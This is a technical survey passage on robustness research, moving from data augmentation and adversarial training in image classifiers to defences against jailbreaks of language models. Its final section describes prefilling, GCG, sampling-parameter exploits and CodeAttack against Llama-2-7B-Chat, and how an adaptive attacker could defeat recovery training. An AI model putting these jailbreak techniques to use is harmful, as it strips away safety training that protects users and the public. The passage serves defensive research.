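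They tested this account by adding noise of fixed strength in a narrow band of frequencies. In the lowest band, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained and adversarially trained ones. With high-frequency noise, those two did far better than the ordinary network. Filtering out high frequencies before the images reached a network had much the same effect as noise training, raising accuracy on Gaussian blur from 73% to 89% and lowering it on contrast changes from 82% to 69%.

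Yin and colleagues also found that frequency does not fully explain the results. Training on noise with the same frequency profile as fog reduced accuracy in fog from 74% to 46% at the highest severity, rather than improving it. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because photographs contain much more information in the low ones.

AutoAugment avoided most of these trade-offs by using a wider range of alterations, and it beat ordinary training on all but one corruption. But Yin and colleagues found frequencies at which the AutoAugment network was less robust than the ordinary one. They also found that adding a single wave pattern to ImageNet photographs could cut accuracy to less than 10% while leaving the photographs recognisable to people. An attacker could add such a pattern without knowing the network's weights.

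### The average gain depends on resemblance

Training on one distortion often doesn't carry over to unseen distortions, because networks tend to memorise properties of the one they trained on. Geirhos and colleagues showed this in 2018, as Hendrycks and colleagues recount. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a similar result from 2016, in which fine-tuning on one type of blur wasn't enough to handle other types.

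In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the CIFAR-100 image dataset. Compared with ordinary training, adding one kind of random noise cut the average error over 19 corruptions from 51.3% to 46.3%. All of that gain came from the four noise corruptions. On the other 15, the error was 46.4%, against 46.2% for ordinary training. Training on a mixture of three kinds of noise at many strengths lowered the error on those 15 to 41.8%. Both noise-trained networks made more errors on clean pictures than the ordinary one.

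AugMix and similar methods improve scores on corruptions that their designers deliberately kept out of training. But Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that these corruptions are less separate from the training augmentations than they seem. For example, AugMix contains no blur, but it averages shifted copies of a picture, and the result looks like motion blur.

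To test the idea, they trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine basic operations. They then used the internal features of a separate network to measure the distance between each combination and each corruption in CIFAR-10-C. The rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. They also trained on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels), and the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise. This fits the coverage guarantee, under which a corruption must appear in training but can be rare.

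Mintun and colleagues then designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that were least like the benchmark's, at severities that made them about equally hard for an ordinary network. On ImageNet, the plain error rates were:

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in random squares) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
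| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix looked equally good on the standard benchmark, but Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its advantage on the new corruptions. On CIFAR-10, AugMix's error rose from 11.1% to 16.0% while the ordinary network's stayed at 27%, so AugMix kept about 70% of its gain. Five robust networks that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so the new corruptions are unlikely to have been simply harder.

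Augmentation did better in these experiments than in the earlier ones on single distortions. Broad random variety helps with changes that nobody planned for, but unevenly. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix cut the error on one new corruption by 31 points and on another by about two. Results on real photographs are less clear. *The Many Faces of Robustness* cites one group that used a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set and concluded that augmentation didn't significantly improve results. Mintun and colleagues suggest that such disagreements could arise because some natural changes resemble the synthetic corruptions and others don't.

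Mintun and colleagues chose corruptions for their distance from the benchmark, using a method they settled on before looking at how the augmented networks scored. They were not trying to make the networks fail, as an adversary would by choosing corruptions for the errors they cause.

### The same networks under optimised attack

Calian and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness on the same networks. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10, recorded error rates on CIFAR-10-C, and then attacked the classifiers with one of the strongest combinations of methods then available.

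They limited the attacker in two ways. An ℓ2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered lists of pixel values, where each value runs from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to any single value, so a limit of 1/255 allows a change of one step on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. According to Siedel and colleagues, the common test limits for CIFAR are 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. An ℓ2 distance of 0.5 is less than a tenth of the typical length of the random noise in Ford's example, where a classifier with a 1% error rate still labels almost all the noisy images correctly.

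| Training | Error on random corruptions | Accuracy, ℓ2 up to 0.5 | Accuracy, ℓ∞ up to 1/255 | Accuracy, ℓ∞ up to 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.37% | 0.00% | 17.37% | 0.47% |
| AugMix | 12.26% | 0.13% | 42.26% | 7.17% |
| DeepAugment | 11.94% | 3.46% | 60.16% | 23.55% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 7.99% | 2.87% | 62.78% | 23.21% |

AugMix removed more than half of the errors on random corruptions, but the network classified only 0.13% of pictures correctly under the ℓ2 attack. DeepAugment reached 3.46%. When the attacker could change a picture by up to 1.0, every network in the table had 0.00% accuracy.

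The ℓ∞ results are less bleak. At a limit of 1/255, accuracy rose from 17% to 42% with AugMix and to 60% with DeepAugment. But 1/255 is a very tight limit. Even changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR picture by 2/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of only $\sqrt{3072}\times 2/255$, or 0.43, so every attack in the last column also falls within the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. At the common limit of 8/255, accuracy cannot be higher than at 2/255. Augmentation seems to have moved the nearest errors slightly farther away, but an attacker working within an ordinary limit could still reach nearly all of them.

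The last two rows show that adding AugMix to DeepAugment removed another third of the errors on random corruptions, but accuracy under the ℓ2 attack fell from 3.46% to 2.87%.

In their introduction, Calian and colleagues give corruption errors that differ from those above, 10.90% for AugMix and 8.11% for DeepAugment. The first comes from the AugMix paper, where it is the result for a different network design, and the second matches no entry in their tables. The error rates above are for the networks they attacked. For ImageNet, their text and table conflict on accuracy under attack, so the CIFAR-10 results are more reliable.

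A defence designed to resist optimised perturbations can also fail at that purpose and still be useful on average. Attackers soon broke one such defence, adversarial logit pairing, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a network fine-tuned with it changed its answer 41% less often when a picture underwent slight everyday changes, such as small shifts in brightness.

### What changes when training searches for the worst corruption

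AdversarialAugment replaces DeepAugment's hand-written distortions with a search. Let $c_\phi$ be an image-to-image network with weights $\phi$. For each training picture $x$ with label $y$, the method looks for the change $\delta$ to those weights that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\nu}\; L\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\,y\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the classifier. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, $\nu = 0.015$, so no layer's weights could change by more than 1.5% of their overall size. The search starts at a random $\delta$ and takes ten steps, each in a direction that raises the classifier's loss. If the resulting picture is too distorted, the program blends it back towards the original. The classifier then trains on the result. The search makes this far more expensive than AugMix, which needs at most nine simple picture operations for each altered copy.

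Calian and colleagues repeated their tests with the search added to each kind of training. The table gives the results before and after, for the sharpening network called EDSR, which DeepAugment also uses:

| Other augmentation | Error on random corruptions | Accuracy, ℓ2 up to 0.5 | Accuracy, ℓ∞ up to 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4% → 15.5% | 0.0% → 9.3% | 0.5% → 41.1% |
| AugMix | 12.3% → 9.4% | 0.1% → 6.9% | 7.2% → 35.1% |
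| DeepAugment | 11.9% → 12.4% | 3.5% → 26.3% | 23.6% → 56.3% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 8.0% → 7.8% | 2.9% → 18.6% | 23.2% → 50.0% |

In the bottom two rows, the search barely changed the error on random corruptions but raised accuracy under the ℓ2 attack more than sixfold. DeepAugment had already exposed the classifier to distortions from the same sharpening network, so the search mainly changed how they were chosen. Of these experiments, this comparison comes closest to separating the effect of searching for distortions from that of sampling them.

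The separation isn't perfect, because DeepAugment's distortions also differ in kind from small changes to the weights. Calian and colleagues ran a cleaner test by setting the number of search steps to zero, which draws $\delta$ at random from the set that AdversarialAugment searches. The error on random corruptions was then 28.4%, hardly better than with ordinary training. It fell to 17.9% with two search steps and 15.5% with ten, so most of the benefit came from the first two. Searching the set therefore helped the average case much more than sampling from it. Calian and colleagues don't report how the network trained on random draws performed under attack.

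Random sampling fails here because the sharpening network has about 1.4 million weights, and a small random change to all of them seldom points in a direction that matters to the classifier, just as random noise seldom points towards the decision boundary. DeepAugment also samples at random, but from large distortions that people designed. Used alone, it had an error of 11.9% on random corruptions, against 15.5% for AdversarialAugment. A well-chosen distribution can therefore do better in the average case than a search over a narrow set.

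The choice of set also affects worst-case accuracy. When Calian and colleagues searched over the compression network instead of the sharpening one, accuracy under the ℓ2 attack reached 23%. But accuracy on clean pictures dropped from 91% to 75%, and the error on random corruptions was no better than after ordinary training. They also found that both image-to-image networks could closely imitate most of the benchmark's corruption types but did poorly on brightness and snow.

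Even the best of these results is far from safe. None of the searches covered direct changes to pixels, which the attacker used. By comparison, a classifier that Calian and colleagues trained against such changes kept 67% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack.

### From pictures to other models

These experiments show that a large fall in average error, even on changes that the developer kept out of training, is not by itself evidence that an optimised attack will fail. This holds for any model, because two kinds of training lowered average error without making optimised attacks fail. The size of the gap between average-case and worst-case robustness is specific to these classifiers, and there are at least three reasons to expect a different gap in language models.

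An attacker can follow the gradient to an image model's error in a few steps because pixels vary continuously. Text is discrete, so attacks such as GCG need a far longer search. An augmented language model might therefore withstand attackers with little compute, or it might only appear robust because the search was too weak to find its errors.

The attacker's goal also differs. In the image tests any wrong label counted as a success, while a jailbreak has to produce an answer that is harmful and preferably useful. For Ford's panda photograph, the nearest error with a chosen label was almost eight times as far away as the nearest error of any kind, which suggests how much this difference could matter. But attackers of language models also have options that these tests don't include, such as writing the start of the answer.

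Training also differs, because the classifiers learned to recognise objects from the augmented pictures themselves, whereas refusal training adjusts a model that has already learned a great deal from other text. That earlier learning could help if the model already understands that two differently worded requests ask for the same thing, but it could hurt if the model can still produce the harmful answers after fine-tuning and is only less likely to do so.

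A comparable experiment on language models would test one model on fresh samples from its training distribution, on changes unlike those in training, and under an attack optimised against it. It would also need a second model trained on the worst cases found by searching the same family of changes. Without the second model, researchers could not tell whether an attack succeeded because the developer chose too narrow a family or because sampling covered the family badly, and these problems have different remedies.

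## Image experiments: which training methods improved the worst case

Most of the image classifiers that resisted optimised perturbations were trained on perturbations optimised against them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method. Its network correctly labelled 45.8% of CIFAR-10 test pictures when an attacker who knew the network's weights could change every pixel value by up to 8/255. An ordinarily trained network gets essentially none right under such an attack.

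### Searching inside the training loop

Mądry and colleagues aim to minimise the worst-case loss, where the permitted changes are those that move no pixel value by more than a limit $\varepsilon$. For each batch of training pictures, the program does the following:

1. It moves each picture to a random point within the permitted set.
2. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel value and moves every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. Any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original goes back to the limit.
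3. It repeats the second step a fixed number of times. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$.
4. It updates the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. The next time a picture comes up, the search starts again against the new weights.

This search is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step is $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L\big)$, where $\Pi$ projects the result back onto the permitted set.

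Each weight update treats the altered images as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the search finds the alteration that maximizes it. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but the loss on altered images fell steadily during training.

It is harder to know how close the search comes to the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each test image they examined. The runs ended at many different perturbations but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks wouldn't do much better. A far worse perturbation could still exist in an isolated spot where this kind of search would miss it.

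The accuracy of the trained CIFAR-10 network depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Seven-step perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| One gradient step | 56.1% |
| Seven steps, as in training | 50.0% |
| Twenty steps | 45.8% |

A tester who tried only the perturbations from the ordinary copy would have concluded that the network was almost immune.

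Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave every picture the same label, though they could learn the task from unaltered pictures.

### Cheaper searches that the network learned to spoil

A method that needs less computation takes a single gradient step of the full permitted size. This works well if the loss rises in a roughly straight line away from the picture. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) points out that a network can lower its training loss against such an attack either by becoming robust or by acquiring a loss surface that curves sharply around each picture, so that the gradient there points in a useless direction.

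They found the sharp curvature in an ImageNet network that had trained on single-step perturbations of up to 16/256. The table gives error rates at that limit:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on single steps |
|---|---|---|
| The single-step attack used in training | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| The same attack after a small random move | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

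The random move requires no extra gradient computation, yet it more than doubled the trained network's error rate. Perturbations computed on other networks also caused errors on about 36% of pictures, more than those computed from the trained network's own gradients. An attacker who knows the weights can use either kind, so an error rate of 26.6% could not have been the worst case.

Adding the random move to the training attack didn't solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network this way on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its accuracy was more than 90% against the training attack but 18.0% against a 20-step search.

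### Stored attacks

Another way to save computation is to attack a different network in advance and train on the resulting examples, which is a form of augmentation. Na and colleagues (2018) did this in part. They attacked one network with many gradient steps and added the results to the training data of a second. The only other attacks used to train the second network were single-step. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) put the method's accuracy under attack at about 15% when each pixel value could change by up to 0.015, roughly 4/255. Mądry's method kept over 70% at the same limit. The methods also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the precomputed examples.

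Tramèr and colleagues tested stored attacks more directly. For each training batch, they computed single-step perturbations on either the current network or one of a few fixed networks, chosen at random. They then attacked the trained network with perturbations from networks that had not been used in training, and recorded the error rate under the most damaging attack. The error rate was 51.2% after ordinary training, 40.8% after training on the network's own single-step perturbations, and 33.4% when three fixed networks also supplied perturbations. But adding the fixed networks made little difference to the error rate against an attacker who knew the trained network's weights and used two steps or a random first move.

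A public competition in 2017 scored each defence by its average accuracy over all the submitted attacks, which can hide this kind of weakness. The winner averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against the most effective attack. Another team randomly altered images before passing them to a network that Tramèr and colleagues had released, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack.

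### How AutoAttack became the standard test

Many published defences had defeated only the attacks their designers tried. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference whose designers claimed they could withstand attackers who knew the network's weights. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues' term for gradients that don't give an attacker a usable search direction. Some rounded pixel values, which leaves no gradient to follow, and others resized pictures at random, which makes each gradient unreliable. The researchers replaced the missing gradients with approximations and averaged the random ones over many draws. This broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

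One of these defences combined coarse rounding with adversarial training, but it trained against a weak search for adversarial images. The network kept 80% accuracy against that search but only 30% against the attack by Athalye and colleagues, less than the 47% that Mądry's network kept without the rounding. Including a search in training is therefore not enough if the attacker has a better one. Of the claims made for these defences, only Na's modest one and Mądry's held up.

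AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, leaves fewer choices to the person testing a defence. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and a random search that needs no gradients and so is useful against defences that make gradients unreliable. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, its automatic checks that the search has converged, and the variety of its attacks. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it has been tested on more than 50 models and remains the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers.

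AutoAttack optimises its perturbations against each network, but it uses the same procedure every time, so a defence can still happen to do better against it than against other attacks. *RobustBench*, which introduced the ranking, therefore invites attacks tailored to particular defences, and the ranking uses the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained. One entry's accuracy fell from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% under a tailored attack, another's from 71.28% to 64.20%, and a third's from 18.50% to 7.40%.

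In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% against changes of up to 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the same network first in June. On CIFAR-100, the best figure was 42.66%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports a best AutoAttack result of 62.12% on ImageNet, at the tighter limit of 4/255. Bunzel also notes that the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so these figures may reflect fading interest in the benchmark as much as the limits of the methods.

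### Augmentation inside adversarial training

Much of the progress since Mądry's work came from using more images in adversarial training. The figures in the table are from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking. The models listed from 2020 to 2023 all use the same network design, WideResNet-70-16.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.00% |
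| Mądry's method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial, no added pictures (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Adversarial, 1 million generated pictures (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Adversarial, 100 million generated pictures (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Adversarial, 50 million generated pictures (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Adversarial, 300 million generated pictures, larger network (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

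The network trained with 1 million generated pictures comes from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021). The researchers were trying to prevent robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on new pictures starts to fall while training continues. Earlier researchers had found little benefit from stronger augmentation in adversarial training, but Rebuffi and colleagues got a benefit by also averaging the network's weights during training. They used CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes the labels to match, and added pictures from a generative model. The training program chooses these pictures without regard to the network's weaknesses, then searches around each one for the worst perturbation, as in Mądry's method.

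Robust accuracy rose by 7.06 points over the 2020 network, but the two networks differed in several ways. RobustBench also lists two WideResNet-70-16 networks trained on extra real photographs. The one from 2020 scored 65.87%, and Rebuffi's, which used CutMix, scored 66.56%. This much smaller difference of 0.69 points suggests that augmentation helps adversarial training most when real photographs are scarce. The quality of generated images seems to matter too, since the 2023 network did better with 50 million generated images than one from 2021 did with 100 million, though their training may also have differed in other ways.

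### Noise training moved the nearest error too

Augmentation can increase the distance to the nearest error even without a search for worst-case inputs. Ford and colleagues checked their flat-boundary formula on networks that included an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Mądry's adversarially trained one, and one trained with Gaussian noise whose scale varied at random up to $\sigma = 0.4$. On average, noise training and adversarial training both raised the noise scale that the network could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error, compared with ordinary training. Noise training increased the tolerance more, while adversarial training increased the distance more.

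The formula predicts that these two quantities rise together, but it doesn't predict how networks perform under other corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, average accuracy was 76.3% for the ordinary network, 80.9% for the adversarially trained one and 74.7% for the one trained on noise up to 0.4. Training on noise up to 0.4 therefore moved the nearest errors farther away but slightly lowered average accuracy across corruptions. A network trained on milder noise, up to 0.1, averaged 81.2% but had the same weakness at low contrast that Yin and colleagues found.

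Ford and colleagues also tested several defences that had relied on spoiled gradients, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. They recommend noise as an easy check on new defences. However, an effective defence can fail this check. Mądry's MNIST network resists small worst-case changes, but its accuracy under noise of $\sigma = 0.3$ was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

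### A guarantee from noise and voting

Noise training can also support a proof. In randomised smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture, and the most common label becomes the answer. Let the noise have scale $\sigma$, and let $p$, which must exceed one half, be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the picture with a straight-line length below

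$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the outcome of the vote.

To see why, suppose that an attacker shifts the picture by $\delta$, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Some copies leave the region where the classifier gives the winning label. For a given $p$, the loss is greatest if that region has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. In that case the winning label's share of the vote falls to

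$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|$ is less than $R$. A region of any other shape loses no more votes than this, so the guarantee holds for every classifier, however irregular its boundaries.

With $p = 99\%$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the radius is 0.233, the same as in the example of a linear classifier with a 1% error rate. For a single classifier with curved boundaries, that number was only an estimate of the distance to the nearest error. The certificate guarantees that the vote's answer cannot change within that distance, but not that the answer is correct.

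The theorem doesn't require training on noisy images, but without that training the radius would usually be too small to be useful, because an ordinary classifier makes so many mistakes on heavily noisy pictures that its most common prediction has only a small lead. A larger $\sigma$ can give a larger radius only if the classifier stays accurate enough under the extra noise. Ford and colleagues trained and tested CIFAR-10 networks at several noise scales, and accuracy fell from 90.4% at $\sigma = 0.075$ to 62.2% at $\sigma = 0.25$.

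Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from a sample of votes. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, $p$ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$. Larger radii require more copies, and each prediction requires running the network once per copy.

### Compute, accuracy and the limits of the permitted set

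With seven search steps, adversarial training needs roughly eight forward and backward passes through the network for each weight update instead of one. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) adds loss terms that keep the network's gradients useful for finding attacks, and reports that networks trained with single steps then withstood multi-step attacks. RobustBench lists three methods designed for speed, with robust accuracies between 43.2% and 44.8%, about the same as Mądry's. A short search can therefore work if the designer prevents the network from learning to defeat only that search. The best results still took a lot of computing, since the leading network trained on 300 million generated images for a task whose original training set has 50,000.

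Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design:

| Test | Permitted change | Average loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 up to 0.5 | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ up to 4/255 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | 17.5 points |

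About half of the comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Counting only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 accuracy loss to 14.0 points and barely changes the others. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 average 93.65% accuracy on unaltered images, so robust networks now lose less accuracy than they used to, but the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%.

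Protection also weakens outside the set of changes that the training covered. Mądry's MNIST network, trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, lost accuracy sharply just beyond that limit. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ perturbations gives limited protection under other measures of distance. Random changes can also reduce accuracy. When Ford and colleagues turned a random fifth of the pixels black, the accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network fell to 27.5%, while an ordinary network still scored 81.4%.

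*Auto-ART* (2026) argues for testing every network under several distance measures, because a single measure can hide failures. But training against one kind of attack sometimes protects against others too. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small changes to the network design and training scheme improved robustness to the ℓ∞ attacks used in training, and improved it even more against unseen ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

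### The lesson that the image results support

Augmentation alone rarely protected image classifiers against worst-case attacks, although it often slightly increased the change to an image needed to cause an error. It also contributed to methods that did much better. Rebuffi and colleagues used it to supply starting points for a search, and Cohen and colleagues used it to make a vote decisive enough for a useful guarantee. In both cases, the protection against the adversary came from something other than random sampling. That protection was still partial, since an attacker restricted to changes of 8/255 can defeat the leading CIFAR-10 network on about a quarter of pictures.

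## Language model experiments: training refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer

Recovery training applies augmentation to the model's answer instead of the user's request. Qi and colleagues took Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned it on harmful answers that switch to refusals partway through. When an attacker wrote the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model went on to give harmful help 57.0% of the time, compared with 4.5% for the retrained model. GCG attacks optimised against each model also succeeded less often after the training, but the drop was smaller, from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests.

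### Refusal training changes mainly the opening

Refusals from these models follow a formula. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues tested how much those few words matter by supplying them to base models, which have had no safety training. The table gives the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge scored as harmful:

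| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A base model learns from ordinary text that people who begin by declining a request seldom go on to help. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by raising the probability of a refusal's opening words and changing little else.

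To check whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues measured how far safety training had moved the model's predictions at each position of a harmful answer. They used KL divergence, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next token is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero if the distributions match and grows as $p$ favours tokens that $q$ considers unlikely. Suppose that the safety-trained model begins with a refusal word 96% of the time and the base model does so 5% of the time. Treating all other words as one option, the divergence is about 2.7. If the two models later give some word probabilities of 30% and 28%, the divergence there is about 0.001.

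A jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. At each token in these answers, Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained model's prediction with the base model's, given the same request and preceding text. For both Llama and Gemma, the predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later. Supplying more of the harmful answer also raised the safety-trained models' rate of harmful output from near zero to over 50%.

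Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. People who write example answers have no reason to write one that starts helping with a crime and then refuses. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply such examples either, because it scores the model's own answers, and a model that almost always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening to recover from. In the extreme case, a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero but, once that token is in place, gives the rest a probability of one. The model would never produce this answer on its own, but an attacker would need to supply only one token to get it.

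### Building the recovery examples

Each safety recovery example starts from a triplet: a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The training program cuts the harmful answer off after $k$ tokens and places the refusal directly after the cut, even in mid-sentence. The resulting text reads as though the writer had abruptly changed their mind. Qi and colleagues minimised

$$\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r)\sim D_H,\;k\sim P_k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] \;+\; (1-\alpha)\;\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D_B}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

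The first term raises the probability of the refusal given the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful text that precedes it. The distribution $P_k$ sets $k=0$ half the time, which gives ordinary refusal training, and otherwise draws $k$ uniformly from 1 to 100.

The second term preserves the model's usefulness by training it to answer harmless instructions as it did before. $D_B$ contains such instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, with answers from the original Llama-2-7B-Chat. Refusals have a weight of $\alpha = 0.2$.

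The safety data came from just 256 triplets. The original model wrote the refusals, and a copy fine-tuned to be harmful wrote the harmful answers. Each training batch held 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones, and training made ten passes through the triplets, or about 160 weight updates. Qi and colleagues excluded requests that overlapped with their test sets. Meta's safety training isn't public, so they could not add the examples to it and instead fine-tuned the finished model, which they consider suboptimal.

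### Larger gains on attacks that resemble the training data

Qi and colleagues tested prefilling, GCG and a sampling exploit. The exploit asks for one answer at each of 49 settings of the parameters that control randomness and keeps the most harmful. MaliciousInstruct and AdvBench are the sets of requests that the designers of the sampling exploit and of GCG had used. The June 2024 version of the paper and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 give the same success rates:

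| Attack | Requests | Before | After | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% | 92% |
| Sampling exploit | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% | 79% |
| Sampling exploit | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% | 99% |
| GCG | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% | 71% |
| GCG | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% | 50% |

Only answers with the judge's top score of five counted as successes, so the rates leave out answers that the judge considered partly harmful.

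The prefilling test closely resembles the training. The requests were new and a different model wrote the harmful answers, but the prefill lengths, 5 and 40 tokens, both fall within the range of cut-off points used in training. Nobody searched for openings that would keep the model from recovering. The test therefore measures something close to average-case robustness, and recovery training did very well on it.

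On HEx-PHI, where all three attacks faced the same requests, the training reduced the success rate of GCG, the optimised attack, the least. GCG's success rate halved, while that of 40-token prefilling fell by more than nine tenths. The ranking is less clear across benchmarks, because GCG's success rate fell by 71% on AdvBench.

CodeAttack, which disguises a harmful request as a programming task, was also hard to stop. It still succeeded 53.5% of the time, down from 82.5%. Qi and colleagues emphasise that they built the model to show that deeper refusals are possible and useful, and that they did not expect it to stop every jailbreak.

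Training with a wider range of cut-off points made prefilling attacks much less successful. When Qi and colleagues drew $k$ from no more than 5 tokens, 40-token prefilling still succeeded 41.8% of the time. Raising the maximum to 25, 50 and 100 reduced this to 15.2%, 8.5% and 4.5%. The result for 25 shows that the model can somewhat recover from openings longer than any in training, but less reliably than from openings within the training range. An attacker who controls the opening can also make it longer than 100 tokens or use tokens that the model would rarely produce, which other researchers later tried.

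### Why a GCG result is a lower bound

Qi and colleagues ran GCG separately on the original and the retrained model, which is a stricter test than reusing text optimised on the original. In each run, they optimised one piece of text over 50 requests for 500 steps. Some runs found nothing useful, so they did ten runs per model and averaged the three most successful. They call this average the model's worst-case performance, though it is the worst case only among those ten runs.

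An attacker who can read the weights has better options, such as optimising separate text for each request. This gives the search more freedom than a single text that must work on all of them. More steps or starting points could also help. Even without further optimisation, the attacker could try the text from all ten runs on each request and succeed if any of them worked.

GCG's objective is also poorly matched to this defence. The attack optimises only for a short phrase of agreement at the start of the answer, because a model with shallow refusals will usually go on to give the rest. Recovery training teaches the model to refuse even after it has begun to help, so GCG can reach its objective and still get a refusal. An attacker who knew about the defence could optimise for a longer harmful passage, or against a refusal appearing later in the answer.

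Part of the drop from 65.6% to 19.0% may therefore reflect an attack aimed at the wrong target rather than a shortage of text that would work. The worst-case success rate on AdvBench is at least 19.0%. Qi and colleagues say in their conclusion that future adaptive attacks might defeat the method.

The retrained Llama resisted GCG on about four fifths of the requests, whereas an image classifier trained with AugMix had almost no accuracy under an optimised attack. The two results aren't directly comparable, because GCG is a much weaker search than the attacks on pixels and sometimes fails even on an undefended model.

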